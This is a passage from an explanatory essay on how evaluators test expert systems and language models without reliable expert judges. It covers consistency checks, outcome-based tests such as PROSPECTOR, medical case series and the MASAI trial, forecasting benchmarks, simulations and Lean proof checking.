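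Large violations were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent. After the move Leela recommended, its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of violations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to search for bad cases, they found up to nine times as many large violations as with random sampling, so a low rate on random cases can be falsely reassuring.

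The forecasting experiment tested two OpenAI models on 380 questions, in 1,220 variants. The table gives the share of question sets with a strong violation, as the study defined it.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move only one way over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
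| Bayes' rule: P(A if B) × P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' replies explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. Fluri and colleagues took GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule as a sign that complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. However, the rows aren't directly comparable, because the measure for Bayes' rule takes a square root. A gap of 0.04 between the two sides therefore counts as strong, while negation requires a gap of 0.2.

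In law, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects and to versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. They also tested a smaller model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its findings of "no violation" changed to "violation".

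Fluri and colleagues claimed that each violation proves at least one answer wrong, though not which one, and that models with such flaws can't be trusted with high-stakes decisions. They also said that passing the checks would not make a model trustworthy. Violations alone are not enough to support their conclusion about high-stakes decisions, because Leela contradicts itself and still beats every human player, and MYCIN's specialist judges contradicted themselves in at least 4.6 per cent of their verdicts. To choose between a system and a person, an evaluator also needs to know how often the person violates the same relations.

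### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Consistency checks would be much more useful if consistent systems were also more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this with eight language models, prompted in different ways, on questions whose outcomes were already known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

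The table shows how strongly inconsistency on different relations correlated with the Brier score. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Relation | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same relation for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
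| "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten relations together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues mention that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question passes several of the checks. By their definitions, this forecaster passes seven of the ten. It fails the two checks on conditional probability, where 50 per cent times 50 per cent gives 25 per cent, and the one that splits "A or B" into separate parts. The two conditional checks were the best guides to accuracy on both sets of questions, perhaps because forecasters can't satisfy them by hedging.

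General ability explains part of the correlation, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on part of MMLU, the general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly below the figures for all ten relations. The sample of forecasters was also small.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship between coherence and accuracy among 15 models that forecast share returns. Each model gave probabilities for 14 related events on each of 100 occasions. The ranking by coherence closely matched the ranking by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

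The models varied much more in coherence than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least, while Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. For the most coherent model, the contradictions prove only that the worst of the 14 forecasts is off by at least 0.2 percentage points on average. Contradictions may therefore help to rank forecasters, but they are a poor measure of how wrong a good forecaster is.

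The amount of incoherence also depended on how the questions were asked. Adding irrelevant details to a prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, and even a relevant news headline increased it. Questions that linked two shares or several days exposed more incoherence than questions about one share on one day. An evaluator can therefore compare two systems' consistency scores only if both answered the same questions in the same form.

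### When developers train for consistency

A measure that predicts accuracy may stop predicting it once developers optimize for it. In an early experiment, Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent on negation but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent on rewording. Paleka and colleagues had a program generate related questions and adjust a model's forecasts until they agreed. The forecasts became more consistent on the relations the program used, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other relations reliably improved.

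The 0.6 and 0.6 example shows why such adjustments have mixed effects. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 reduces the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not the event happens. But if it does happen, the forecast for the event gets worse and only the forecast for its negation improves, so a user who asked only about the event would have been better off with the original 0.6.

Training on actual outcomes aims for accuracy, but it can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that such training reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's consistency violations by 15 per cent on the betting measure and 4 per cent on a statistical one. Violations on "A and B" questions fell by 75 per cent on the betting measure, but consistency on negation got worse.

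Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model to make forecasts both accurate and logically consistent. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as the opposite question or a narrower version of the same event. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 answered them all separately. The trained model then read the forecasts and their reasoning, and revised each forecast. Its training penalised inaccuracy, inconsistency and large departures from the original forecasts.

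Yuan and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones on 1,587 later questions. Negative figures are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums that should equal 1 | Change in violations where one event implies another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving forecasts to a consistent set by calculation | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
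| Asking an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Both methods in the last two rows removed every violation, but the trained model made the forecasts more accurate and the other method made them less accurate. Someone who saw only the consistency scores could not have told the two methods apart. The trained model did better mainly because it could read the reasoning. Without the reasoning, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent.

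Yuan and colleagues had actual outcomes for the original questions, which kept the training tied to accuracy. Where outcomes are unavailable, a developer who trained on consistency alone could produce a forecaster as coherent and as wrong as the one who expects every share to rise by 150 per cent. Paleka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could make this harder by inventing new checks to expose further contradictions. Such checks would still miss a false belief that the system applies consistently.

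### Errors in the rules themselves

Rule-based systems allow another kind of check, because an engineer can inspect their rules without running the program. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, describes four kinds of anomaly that suggest a mistake:

- **Redundancy:** a rule adds nothing. If every professor has a doctorate and everyone with a doctorate is a graduate, a further rule that professors are graduates is unnecessary.
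- **Contradiction:** possible facts lead to conclusions that can't both hold.
- **Circularity:** rules lead back to their own starting point, for example from "has a degree" to "is a graduate" and back again.
- **Gaps:** for some possible facts, the rules reach no conclusion when they should.

In 1982, Stanford researchers wrote what Preece believes was the first tool of this kind, for the expert system ONCOCIN. According to Rushby, the tool grouped the rules by the question they answered and listed every combination of the conditions they used. It then looked for combinations where rules conflicted or no rule applied. The list doubles in length with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions produce 1,024 combinations.

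Rushby criticised the early tools for looking for contradictions between only two rules at a time. A medical version of his counterexample has four rules:

1. If the patient has a fever or a headache, suspect meningitis.
2. If the patient has a headache or a head injury, suspect raised pressure in the skull.
3. If you suspect meningitis, order a lumbar puncture.
4. If you suspect raised pressure in the skull, do not order a lumbar puncture.

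No two of these rules contradict each other, but together they recommend both for and against the puncture when a patient has a headache. Rushby describes a method by Bellman and Walter that finds this inconsistency by tracing each recommendation back to the facts that can produce it. A fever or headache leads to the puncture, and a headache or head injury leads to the advice against it, so a headache leads to both.

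Experts still have to say which conclusions are incompatible. Lockheed's checking tool, EVA, could detect unaided that a set of rules might classify someone as both male and not male. It could flag a patient who was male and pregnant only if it was also given a statement that the two can't go together. Preece also warns that an anomaly may be harmless or intentional. Rules that classify a teaching assistant as both staff and student are wrong only at a university where nobody can be both.

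Another tool, TEIRESIAS, looked for patterns in MYCIN's rules. If a physician added a rule that omitted the patient's age when every other rule on the subject included it, the program prompted the physician to confirm that the omission was deliberate. This could catch an accidental omission, but not a factor that all the rules wrongly left out.

Rules can pass all these checks and still be false. A car repair program could recommend new tyres for a slow starter motor without containing a cycle, contradiction or gap. Language models don't have a list of rules that an engineer can inspect, so evaluators mostly have to look for contradictions in the models' answers.

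### Changing the numbers slightly

Many rules also contain estimated numbers. MYCIN's rules carried certainty factors, which expressed how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion. An expert who chose 0.7 could rarely explain why it should not be 0.6. Sensitivity analysis tests how much such choices matter by changing the numbers and running the same cases again. Rushby reports that when MYCIN's developers did this, the exact values made little difference to its behaviour.

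This meant the experts did not have to estimate the certainty factors precisely. It did not show that the conclusions were right, because a program with a missing or false rule can give the same wrong advice at every setting.

Rushby recommended varying the facts of a case as well, partly to get more out of the few cases that experts had time to grade. If a tiny change in a patient's temperature produces a completely different diagnosis, someone should find out why. He acknowledged that this assumes similar cases should have similar answers, which is sometimes false. Unlike a contradiction, then, a sudden change in the answer does not prove an error. For instance, a small rise in local drug resistance can rightly reverse the choice of antibiotic.

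### How badly can it fail?

Rushby (1988) argued in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* that for many systems the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?" Evaluators usually ask how good a system's advice is, but some failures are so serious that the benefits of normal operation can't make up for them. For example, a program may have an excellent average score if it gives 999 patients slightly better advice than a physician would but gives the thousandth patient advice that kills them.

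Rushby's distinction between desired and minimum competency follows from this. The desired level is how well the system should perform, usually compared with experts. The minimum level is how badly it may perform, and is often closer to an ordinary safety requirement, such as that a loading plan keep an army aircraft balanced. Rushby thought that whether people accepted AI software for critical work might depend on stating minimum requirements precisely and demonstrating that the system met them.

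Showing that a program rarely fails dangerously takes many test cases. If it fails in one case in 1,000, a test of 100 random cases will miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. That is too many for specialists to grade by hand, but a program can check them if it tests only for the minimum requirement.

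For a rule-based system, engineers can sometimes check every possible case instead of a sample. Suppose the system must never recommend penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Using the method that found the lumbar puncture contradiction, engineers can collect every set of facts that leads to penicillin and check whether any of them allows an allergy. If none does, the rules can't break the requirement for any patient. EVA had a component for proving that a set of rules would never violate a stated condition. With a language model, developers can instead place a separate program between the model and the user to block any prescription that conflicts with the allergy record. Both safeguards fail if the record is wrong.

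Checking answers against a minimum requirement works only if someone can state that requirement without the missing expert. We know that a loaded aircraft must balance in flight because the physics is well understood, even if the best loading plan is not. Physicians agree that patients should not be given drugs they are allergic to, even when they disagree about treatment. Checking that a system's probabilities are coherent takes no specialist, but a system can pass that check and still give disastrous advice.

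Minimum requirements are much harder to write for omissions than for prohibited actions. For example, a program could be required never to omit a drug that the patient needs. But MYCIN's meningitis panel split evenly over whether one patient needed a second drug, so checking this requirement would mean settling the question that divided the experts. Yet prohibitions alone are too easy to satisfy. A program could avoid prescribing dangerous drugs by prescribing nothing, just as an aircraft-loading program could meet a balance requirement by leaving the aircraft empty.

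Experts may also be wrong about what is dangerous. When physicians still rejected a bacterial cause for stomach ulcers, a panel could reasonably have banned treating ulcers with antibiotics. A system that correctly recommended antibiotics would then have failed the minimum requirement.

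## Can outcomes, simulations or proofs do the grading?

Physicians changed their minds about stomach ulcers because patients' ulcers rarely came back once antibiotics had cleared the bacteria. Evaluators can test an expert system the same way, by comparing its advice with what later happens. If waiting is impractical, they may be able to try the advice in a simulation. In mathematics, a program can check a proof line by line. These methods reduce the need for expert judges, but people still have to choose the cases, build the simulation or write down what the proof must establish.

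### Drilling at Mount Tolman

The best-known outcome test of an early expert system took place on a hill in Washington State. SRI, a research institute in California, built PROSPECTOR in the 1970s to help geologists decide whether a site was worth drilling. Geologists entered their observations, and the program combined them using rules that linked a piece of evidence, E, to a hypothesis, H. As O'Keefe and O'Leary explain, each rule carried two numbers, one for when the evidence was present and one for when it was absent. The first was:

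S = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Finding the evidence multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by S. Suppose the odds of a deposit are 1 to 100, and a certain kind of altered rock is 20 times as common above deposits as elsewhere, so S is 20. Finding that rock raises the odds to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 per cent.

In 1982 Campbell, Hollister and colleagues reported in *Science* that PROSPECTOR had recognised a hidden molybdenum deposit at Mount Tolman. SRI's summary page, *PROSPECTOR*, calls the deposit "hitherto unknown".

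Mining companies knew the hill well. A US Geological Survey record, reproduced in Mines Near Me's *Mount Tolman*, dates the site's discovery to 1912. According to Western Mining History's *Mount Tolman*, the Bear Creek Mining Company drilled 45,000 feet of holes there between 1964 and 1976 and dug a 650-foot tunnel. AMAX then drilled 386,827 feet in a programme that began in 1978, and had spent more than $10 million on drilling by the end of 1980. The two companies had therefore drilled over 130 kilometres of holes before the article appeared, about a tenth of it by Bear Creek.

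The prediction still has some value despite this history, because a company can drill a hill for years and miss its richest part, and the program may have pointed to untested ground. But a correct prediction there is weaker evidence of skill than one on an untouched hillside. If half of all hills with that much drilling contain ore, a program that recommended all of them would be right half the time. To grade the prediction properly, an evaluator would need a dated copy of it, a list of what the geologists told the program, and the program's record at other sites, including its failures.

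An outcome tests the user's observations as well as the program's rules. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a sign that is ten times rarer at sites where the hypothesis is true, so seeing it should divide the hypothesis's odds by ten. If people report the sign correctly only nine times in ten, a report of it should divide the odds by only about 4.4. A program that trusts every report would reject some good sites too confidently, and an evaluator who looked only at the drilling results could not tell whether the rules or the field notes were wrong.

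Whether the prediction succeeded also depends on what it was meant to predict. AMAX gave up its lease in 1982. ICT News reported that when interest in the deposit later revived, the Colville tribes, whose reservation contains it, held a referendum on lifting a mining moratorium. Drilling can show that the metal is there, but whether a mine is worth opening also depends on the metal's price and the people who live nearby.

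### Patients with a confirmed diagnosis

Medical diagnosis offers many more cases with a known answer. At a clinicopathological conference, a physician reasons through a difficult case in front of colleagues, and a pathologist then reveals the diagnosis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published such cases from Massachusetts General Hospital for about a century.

In 1982, Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in general internal medicine, on 19 cases from hospital conferences. The cases contained 43 confirmed diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 found 25 of them, the hospital's physicians found 28, and the conference speakers found 35.

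Microsoft researchers used the same series in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). They turned 304 published cases into exercises that began with a short description of the patient. The person or model then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's best system, which made a language model play the parts of five physicians, was right in 85.5 per cent of cases. The 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent.

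The conference speakers in the 1982 study did far better, finding 81 per cent of the diagnoses. They were specialists who had the full case and time to prepare. The physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists who had to ask for each finding and could not use reference books, search engines or colleagues. Confirmed diagnoses make a better answer key than a panel's opinion, but the evaluator still has to decide which people to compare the system with and what help they should have.

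Later in 2025, Buckley and colleagues assembled more than 7,000 of the journal's conference cases, going back to 1923, in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*. OpenAI's model o3 ranked the confirmed diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 recent cases and in its top ten in 84 per cent, ahead of a group of 20 physicians. The two figures measure different skills. A list of ten may help a physician avoid overlooking a disease, but someone still has to choose which of the ten to treat.

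Editors choose these cases because they are puzzling and instructive, and this selection can change which diagnosis is more likely to be right. Suppose a set of symptoms fits a common disease and a rare one equally well, and the common disease affects a hundred times as many people. A physician in a clinic should favour the common disease. If editors pick the rare disease nine times out of ten because it makes a better lesson, a system that always diagnoses the rare disease will be right on 90 per cent of the published cases and about 1 per cent of the patients in the clinic.

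Requiring a confirmed diagnosis also excludes patients who recovered before anyone found out what was wrong. Nearly everyone in such a collection is seriously ill, so the test can't show how often a system would alarm a healthy person or order a needless biopsy. Following every patient who arrives at a clinic, as Miller proposed, would help, but it takes much longer than taking cases from a journal.

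Published cases may also be in a language model's training data, so Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases for a final test. They still needed a judge, because a disease can have several names and an answer may be only partly right. A language model compared each answer with the confirmed diagnosis, using criteria that physicians had written. Comparing diagnoses is easier than diagnosing the patient, but an error still changes the score.

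### Scoring a stated probability

A system that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain is not simply right or wrong when it rains. The Brier score gives partial credit by averaging the squared errors. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the first and third happen:

Brier score = (0.1² + 0.9² + 0.4²) / 3 ≈ 0.33

Someone who said 0.5 each time would have had a better (lower) score of 0.25. The forecaster favored the correct outcome for two of the three events, but the one confident mistake worsened the score by more than the other two forecasts improved it.

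The score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score over many such events is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is zero only when the forecaster states the true probability. The second part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a probability of 0.9, so the same forecaster will score worse on uncertain questions than on easy ones. Comparing two forecasters is fair only if they answered the same questions or someone has adjusted the scores for difficulty.

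A good score can also hide a lack of skill. If 4 per cent of firms go bankrupt in a year, a program that gives every firm a 4 per cent risk scores 0.038 without distinguishing between them. Plain accuracy has the same fault. O'Keefe and O'Leary note that a program could classify 90 to 95 per cent of firms correctly while identifying no more than a quarter to a half of those that fail.

An expert system's score can be compared with that of a simple formula. In the Oregon study of student grades, the best formula fitted to the actual outcomes had a validity of 0.69, nearly twice that of the expert judges. Rushby suggested using simple formulas as a minimum standard, since a complex expert system has little value if it can't clearly outperform one. He also suggested using them to save experts' time. When the system and the formula agree, the evaluator would check a random sample of the answers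 and accept the rest. When they disagree, the evaluator would send the answer to an expert. The random sample matters because the system and the formula may both make the same mistake.

Language models have been tested against human forecasters on events that have not yet happened, so a model cannot have read the result in training. ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, regularly collects new forecasts and scores them as events occur. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The best models already outperformed the typical member of the public, and the institute extrapolated that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026.

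### Delay and luck

GPT-4.5 was more than seven months old when those results came out. Newer models had made forecasts, but too few of the events had happened to rank the models reliably. In any outcome test of a fast-changing system, the developer may replace the system before the evaluator has a score. This problem is worse for medical advice that takes years to show its effects.

Outcome tests also need many cases because luck affects the scores. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another says 0.6. The first forecaster gains 0.07 points on the second when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't, for an average gain of only 0.01. The gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The test would therefore need about 320 independent questions of this kind for the expected gap to reach statistical significance at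 the usual 5 per cent level.

O'Keefe and O'Leary use Balci and Sargent's terms for the two mistakes a buyer can make. Builder's risk is the chance of rejecting a system that is good enough, and user's risk is the chance of accepting one that isn't. Suppose a hospital accepts any diagnostic program that gets at least 16 of 20 confirmed cases right. It will reject a program that is right 85 per cent of the time in about 17 per cent of tests, and accept one that is right only 70 per cent of the time in about 24 per cent. With 200 cases and the same 80 per cent pass mark, those risks fall to about 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

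The tolerable risk depends on what the system replaces and how serious its errors are. O'Keefe and O'Leary thought a high user's risk was acceptable for R1, the program that configured VAX computers, because the people who previously did the job had performed poorly. For medical systems they wanted the risk to be virtually zero, which they admitted was very hard to show. An overall score can't show that if some errors matter much more than others. A buyer may tolerate a program that mistakes one mild infection for another but not one that mistakes meningitis for flu, so these errors need to be counted separately.

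### When the decision causes the result

Testing more cases doesn't help if the advice itself changes the outcome. O'Keefe, Balci and Smith (1987) gave the example of a bank that caused the trouble its expert had predicted. This effect can be large enough to make a worthless program look skilful.

Suppose 4 per cent of a bank's business customers would fail in a normal year, and a program picks 100 of them at random as bad risks. About four of these would have failed anyway. The bank withdraws credit from all 100, which ruins another 30. The failure rate is now 34 per cent among the customers the program picked and 4 per cent among the rest. O'Keefe and O'Leary conclude that choosing test cases in such fields is difficult, if not impossible.

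A decision can also prevent the outcome that someone correctly predicted. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a program that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because physicians knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. If a hospital had used the program to send low-risk patients home, asthma patients would have lost the care that made their risk low. Outcomes in the same records would still have confirmed the program's predictions, because the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care.

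Some decisions leave no outcome to check. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. If a new program would lend to people the bank turned down, old records can't show whether they would have repaid. Scoring the program only on past borrowers means testing it on people the previous loan officers trusted.

An evaluator can sometimes keep the advice from affecting the outcome by ignoring it in a few cases chosen at random. If the bank kept lending to ten of the 100 firms, the failures among those ten would show how accurate the warnings were, though ten is too few for a precise estimate. The bank would lose money if the warnings were right. In medicine, such a test may be unethical because a physician would have to withhold care from a patient everyone believes is in danger just to check a prediction.

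### Working with the system or without it

A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties by measuring whether people get better results with the system's help. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without it, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. O'Keefe and O'Leary recommended such control groups for systems that only support a human decision. The bank could give the program to a random half of its loan officers and compare the two groups' total losses. If the program caused needless bankruptcies, they would add to those losses instead of counting as successes.

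The MASAI trial in Sweden used real outcomes to test advice on breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with an AI system that rated each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the lower-risk X-rays, and two read the highest-risk ones.

| | With AI | Without AI |
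|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening was due | 82 | 93 |
| Later cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported screening also cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. Cancers found at screening are ambiguous evidence by themselves, because some would never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better measure of what the readers missed. Slightly fewer of these appeared with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial met its goal of showing that the new method was not appreciably worse.

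The women joined in 2021 and 2022, and the figures for later cancers came out in 2026. The result therefore applies to an old version of the software, used by Swedish radiologists under one set of rules. It also doesn't show whether the system was right about any single X-ray. The radiologists may have ignored bad advice from the system on many X-rays, and the trial would still have shown that the combination worked.

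Randomised trials can also show that good advice doesn't reach its users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's replies.

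Physicians wrote the scenarios and set the correct answers, so this trial still relied on expert opinion. Random assignment makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't supply a reference standard. Outcomes such as later cancers provide one, although using them requires far more participants and time.

### Faults put in on purpose

In some fields an evaluator can create cases with known answers instead of waiting for them. Rushby proposed this for subjects with what he called deep knowledge, an accurate and complete model of how things behave. His example is finding faults in an electrical circuit. A mathematical model can calculate the symptoms of any fault the evaluator chooses. Working backwards from the symptoms to the fault is much harder. One sure but slow method is to try every combination of faults until one produces the right symptoms, but with 30 components that each either work or don't,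 there are about a billion combinations.

A diagnostic program is useful because it takes shortcuts. A model of the system it diagnoses is too slow to replace the program but can test it. Rushby called a model used in this way an adversary. The evaluator puts a fault into the model, uses it to calculate the symptoms, gives the symptoms to the program and compares the program's diagnosis with the fault. A computer can repeat this thousands of times without an expert and produce an exact figure for the program's accuracy.

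Comparing the program's diagnosis with the fault the evaluator introduced can mark a reasonable answer wrong when two faults produce the same symptoms. If a lamp and its switch are wired in series, the lamp stays dark whichever is broken, so a program could reasonably blame the switch when the evaluator broke the lamp. The evaluator can fix this by putting the program's diagnosis back into the model. If it produces the same symptoms, the diagnosis fits the evidence, and a good program should then suggest a measurement that would distinguish the two faults.

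A similar method works for planning. O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest comparing a program's plan with the best possible plan when an exact method can find one, as is sometimes possible for factory schedules. A computer can try all 40,320 orders for eight jobs and measure how far the program's schedule falls short of the best. For 20 jobs there are more than two billion billion orders, so the evaluator must either use a more efficient method or assume that the program's performance on small problems carries over to larger ones. The largest shortfall is also worth reporting, since a good average can hide an occasional very bad schedule.

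Expert systems that control machines in real time can be tested on simulated ones. Each run is a test case, and changing the settings produces new ones. This works well for simple, predictable machines, but a simulation of a complex machine is only a model. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that its errors carry over into the test, and that good performance in a simulation does not guarantee good performance on the real machine.

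Suppose a circuit model leaves out damage from damp, which causes 10 per cent of real breakdowns. A program that scores 98 per cent on the simulated faults but can't recognise damp will be right about 88 per cent of the time in the workshop. If the program's builders used the same circuit model to write its rules, the program and its test will share the omission, much as a program shares its source expert's mistaken beliefs. Testing the program on even a few real breakdowns could expose the omission. Technicians can also simulate faults they have already repaired and compare the simulated symptoms with their records.

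Medicine has no complete model of the patient to serve as an adversary, but Microsoft's diagnostic exercise included a small simulation. Published cases report only some test results, so when a physician or model ordered another test, a language model generated a result that fit the case. Otherwise, a missing result might have hinted that the test was irrelevant. But an unrealistic result could have misled a physician or model that had ordered a sensible test, and a wrong diagnosis would still have counted against them.

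### What a proof checker accepts

In mathematics, a valid proof settles whether a statement is true, so no simulation is needed. But checking a long proof by hand is slow, and referees miss mistakes. Proof checkers automate the work. In Lean, one of the most widely used, the author writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language that leaves nothing implicit. A small central program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already accepted.

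For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a proof must show that if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2n for some whole number n. The proof supplies n = k + m, and the checker confirms that 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m). A proof that supplied n = k + m + 1 would fail. Neither prejudice about the author nor a confident, persuasive explanation can affect the result.

Authors can get Lean to accept an incomplete proof by marking an unfinished step with a placeholder or by adding axioms, even one that assumes the conclusion. Lean flags the placeholders and lists the axioms on request, so a reviewer can find both quickly. The kernel could also contain a bug, but a separately written checker can test the same proof.

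The harder task is to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Lean's whole numbers start at zero, and subtraction on them never goes below it, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" seems obviously true to most people, but in Lean it is false when a is 3 and b is 5. A mistake in a theorem's conditions can also make every conclusion provable. This happens if the theorem is about whole numbers that are both greater than 10 and less than 5, because no such numbers exist.

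Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, and volunteers have been translating them into Lean. In late 2025, an AI system from the company Harmonic proved the formal version of problem 124, and Lean accepted the proof. The proof was correct, but mathematicians pointed out that the statement was easier than one in the original literature, which remained open. They had to know the subject to compare the statement with the older papers, but they didn't have to read the proof.

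For most expert systems, a proof can show at most that the advice follows from a set of formal rules. A tax program could prove that its advice follows from a formal version of the tax rules, but a lawyer would still have to confirm that this version matches the law, and the client would have to confirm that the figures are true. Medicine has no agreed axioms from which the right treatment follows.

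### Questions that nobody has answered

Proof lets evaluators test a system on problems that no person has solved. Nobody can leak the answers, and wrong answer keys of the kind Epoch AI found in its earlier collection can't lower the scores. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős (September 2026) contains 68 open problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

A score of two out of 68 can't be read like a 3 per cent exam mark, because nobody knows how many of the problems current methods can solve, and by definition humans had solved none of them at the start. Failing to solve a problem is an error only if the system claims to have solved it, so a separate count of false claims would be at least as useful to someone deciding whether to trust the system's next proof.

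Judging whether a problem is still open depends on human knowledge. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. It had found them in published papers that the mathematician who runs the main list of the problems hadn't known about. The search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics. A proof checker can't detect the difference, because it tests whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

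On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include Lean proofs. For these, referees can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, whether the definitions are standard and whether the result is new. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Someone has to check the arguments for those results too, even if a large number of the formal proofs are sound. Authors may find the most routine arguments easiest to formalise, so the informal ones could have a higher error rate.

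If a referee needed 20 hours for each manuscript, checking all 722 by hand would take more than 14,000 hours, or seven to eight years of full-time work. Referees could instead read a random sample of the informal ones. If they found no serious error in 60, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the rest had one. But a mathematician who wanted to build on a particular result would still have to check it.

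Most unanswered questions have no formal version. UQ (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites on subjects from mathematics to history. Language models screen the answers before people check them, on the theory that it is easier to recognise a bad answer than to write a good one. The best model's answers passed this screening on only 15 per cent of the questions, and early checks by people confirmed that some of those answers were correct.

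When correct answers are rare, an answer that passes such a screening may still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and the screening passes 90 per cent of the correct answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 18 correct ones and 49 wrong ones will pass, so only about 27 per cent of those that pass are right. A human reader then has 67 answers to check instead of 1,000, but still has to find the 18 correct ones, on questions that nobody on the website had been able to answer.

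## Can a weaker judge be helped to grade a stronger system?

Evaluators first tried to help judges by reusing the verdicts of experts who were no longer available. More recently, they have used AI systems to do part of the judge's work.

### Stand-ins for absent experts

From about 2000, Rainer Knauf, Avelino Gonzalez, Setsuo Tsuruta and others developed a way to test rule-based systems with a panel of experts. Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, describe the steps:

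1. A program derives test cases from the system's rules.
2. The system and every expert on the panel solve each case.
3. The evaluators mix up the solutions and remove the names.
4. Every expert rates all the solutions, including his or her own, and states how certain each rating is.
5. The evaluators combine the ratings, giving more weight to experts who seem competent on that case.
6. They look for rules that led to poorly rated solutions and replace them with rules that produce the best-rated one.

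An expert loses weight on a case by answering "I don't know", by marking down their own solution when it is shown without a name, or by proposing a solution that colleagues reject. This weighting would have given less influence to the MYCIN judges who contradicted themselves. However, Knauf and colleagues had to assume that the panel was collectively omniscient, even if no single member was. If the whole profession is wrong about a case, the method's last step replaces a correct rule with a false one.

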